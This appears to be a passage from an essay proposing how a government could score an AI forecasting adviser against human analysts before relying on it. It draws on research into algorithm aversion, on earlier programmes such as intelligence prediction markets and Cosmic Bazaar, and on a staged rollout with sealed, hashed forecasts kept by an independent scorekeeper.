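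A visible record should include the human advisers' scores, because a list of the AI's failures looks alarming on its own. Leaders may still distrust the AI after seeing the comparison, since some of Dietvorst's participants rejected a model they had just seen outperform a human. In a later study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. A leader could let her staff make small adjustments to the AI's forecasts, and score the adjusted forecasts to see whether the changes help.

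Asking people to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's advice has mixed effects. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that this and similar prompts to think reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice, though people liked them less. But in a study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022), veterinary radiologists who first recorded a provisional diagnosis agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Committing first is still useful to the government, because without a first answer nobody can tell how much the advice changed the final one.

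### Earlier government programmes

Accuracy has not been enough to keep government forecasting programmes going. In July 2003 the Pentagon cancelled a planned market on events in the Middle East a day after two senators attacked it as betting on terrorism. The American intelligence tournaments of 2011 to 2015 did better, identifying the first superforecasters, and the winning team's leaders went on to found Good Judgment.

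In 2010 the American agencies also opened a secret prediction market for their own staff. In 2018 Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared its forecasts with the agencies' finished reports. They had analysts read the reports and write down the probabilities these seemed to imply, and found that the market was more accurate than the reports. The agencies closed the market in 2020. A public forecasting programme called INFER later moved from the University of Maryland to RAND, a research organisation.

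Britain opened an internal forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020. The Economist reported a year later that 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts on it. The government has published little about how accurate the forecasts were or whether they changed any decisions. A programme can collect thousands of forecasts without affecting policy if ministers never see the accuracy scores next to the advice they already receive.

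### Building a record before a crisis

A government could avoid this by testing its AI adviser on the questions its human advisers already answer. Each week, a scorekeeper would write ten questions from the current briefings, each with a deadline and rules for deciding the correct answer. The AI adviser and the human teams would get the same files and answer separately. The scorekeeper would seal the answers and publish a hash of each answer file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the file.

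The scorekeeper should have no stake in the result, which rules out the developer, the ministry that owns the advisor and the intelligence service the advisor competes with. A national audit office might keep score, with help from people who can judge whether an event happened.

| Stage | Who sees the AI advisor's forecasts | What the government learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the scorekeeper | Whether they are more accurate than the human advisers' |
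| 2 | Staff, after giving their own forecasts | Whether seeing them makes the staff more accurate |
| 3 | Ministers, for small and frequent decisions | Whether the advice improves results |
| 4 | The prime minister, in a crisis | Whether she relies on it more where its record is better |

The first stage need not take long. Suppose the AI advisor's average Brier score is 0.14 and the human teams' is 0.18, and the gap on single questions has a standard deviation of 0.2. The average gap reaches two standard errors after

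(2 × 0.2 ÷ 0.04)² = 100 questions

which is ten weeks of questions, plus the wait for outcomes. The government would need about as many again for each subject it wanted to judge separately.

Sealing forecasts also keeps them from changing the events they predict, a problem that Xu and colleagues list as unsolved for systems in use. But a sealed warning can't protect anyone, so the scorekeeper could have orders to open a forecast at once if the AI advisor rates a serious danger at least three times as likely as the human teams do. Those cases would need a separate record, because the government might then prevent the event.

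In the second stage, staff would see the AI advisor's forecast on a random half of the questions and then revise their own. They would not know in advance which half, so they would have reason to take their first answer seriously. Comparing their scores before and after would show whether the advice helped, and the weight they gave it would show whether they relied on it more in the subjects where it did better.

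The scorekeeper could also plant faulty advice in exercises and tell staff afterwards whether they caught it. Airports similarly insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert. This would give staff the quick feedback that helped Shaw and Nave's participants, and might keep them from becoming careless after a run of good forecasts. The planted advice should never reach a minister who might act on it.

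The government should set the rules for moving the advisor to a later stage, or back to an earlier one, before it sees the scores. Each new version of the model would start at the first stage while the old one stayed in use. If the developer released a new version every three months, the ten weeks of questions would leave little time to use one before the next arrived, so the government might have to skip some.
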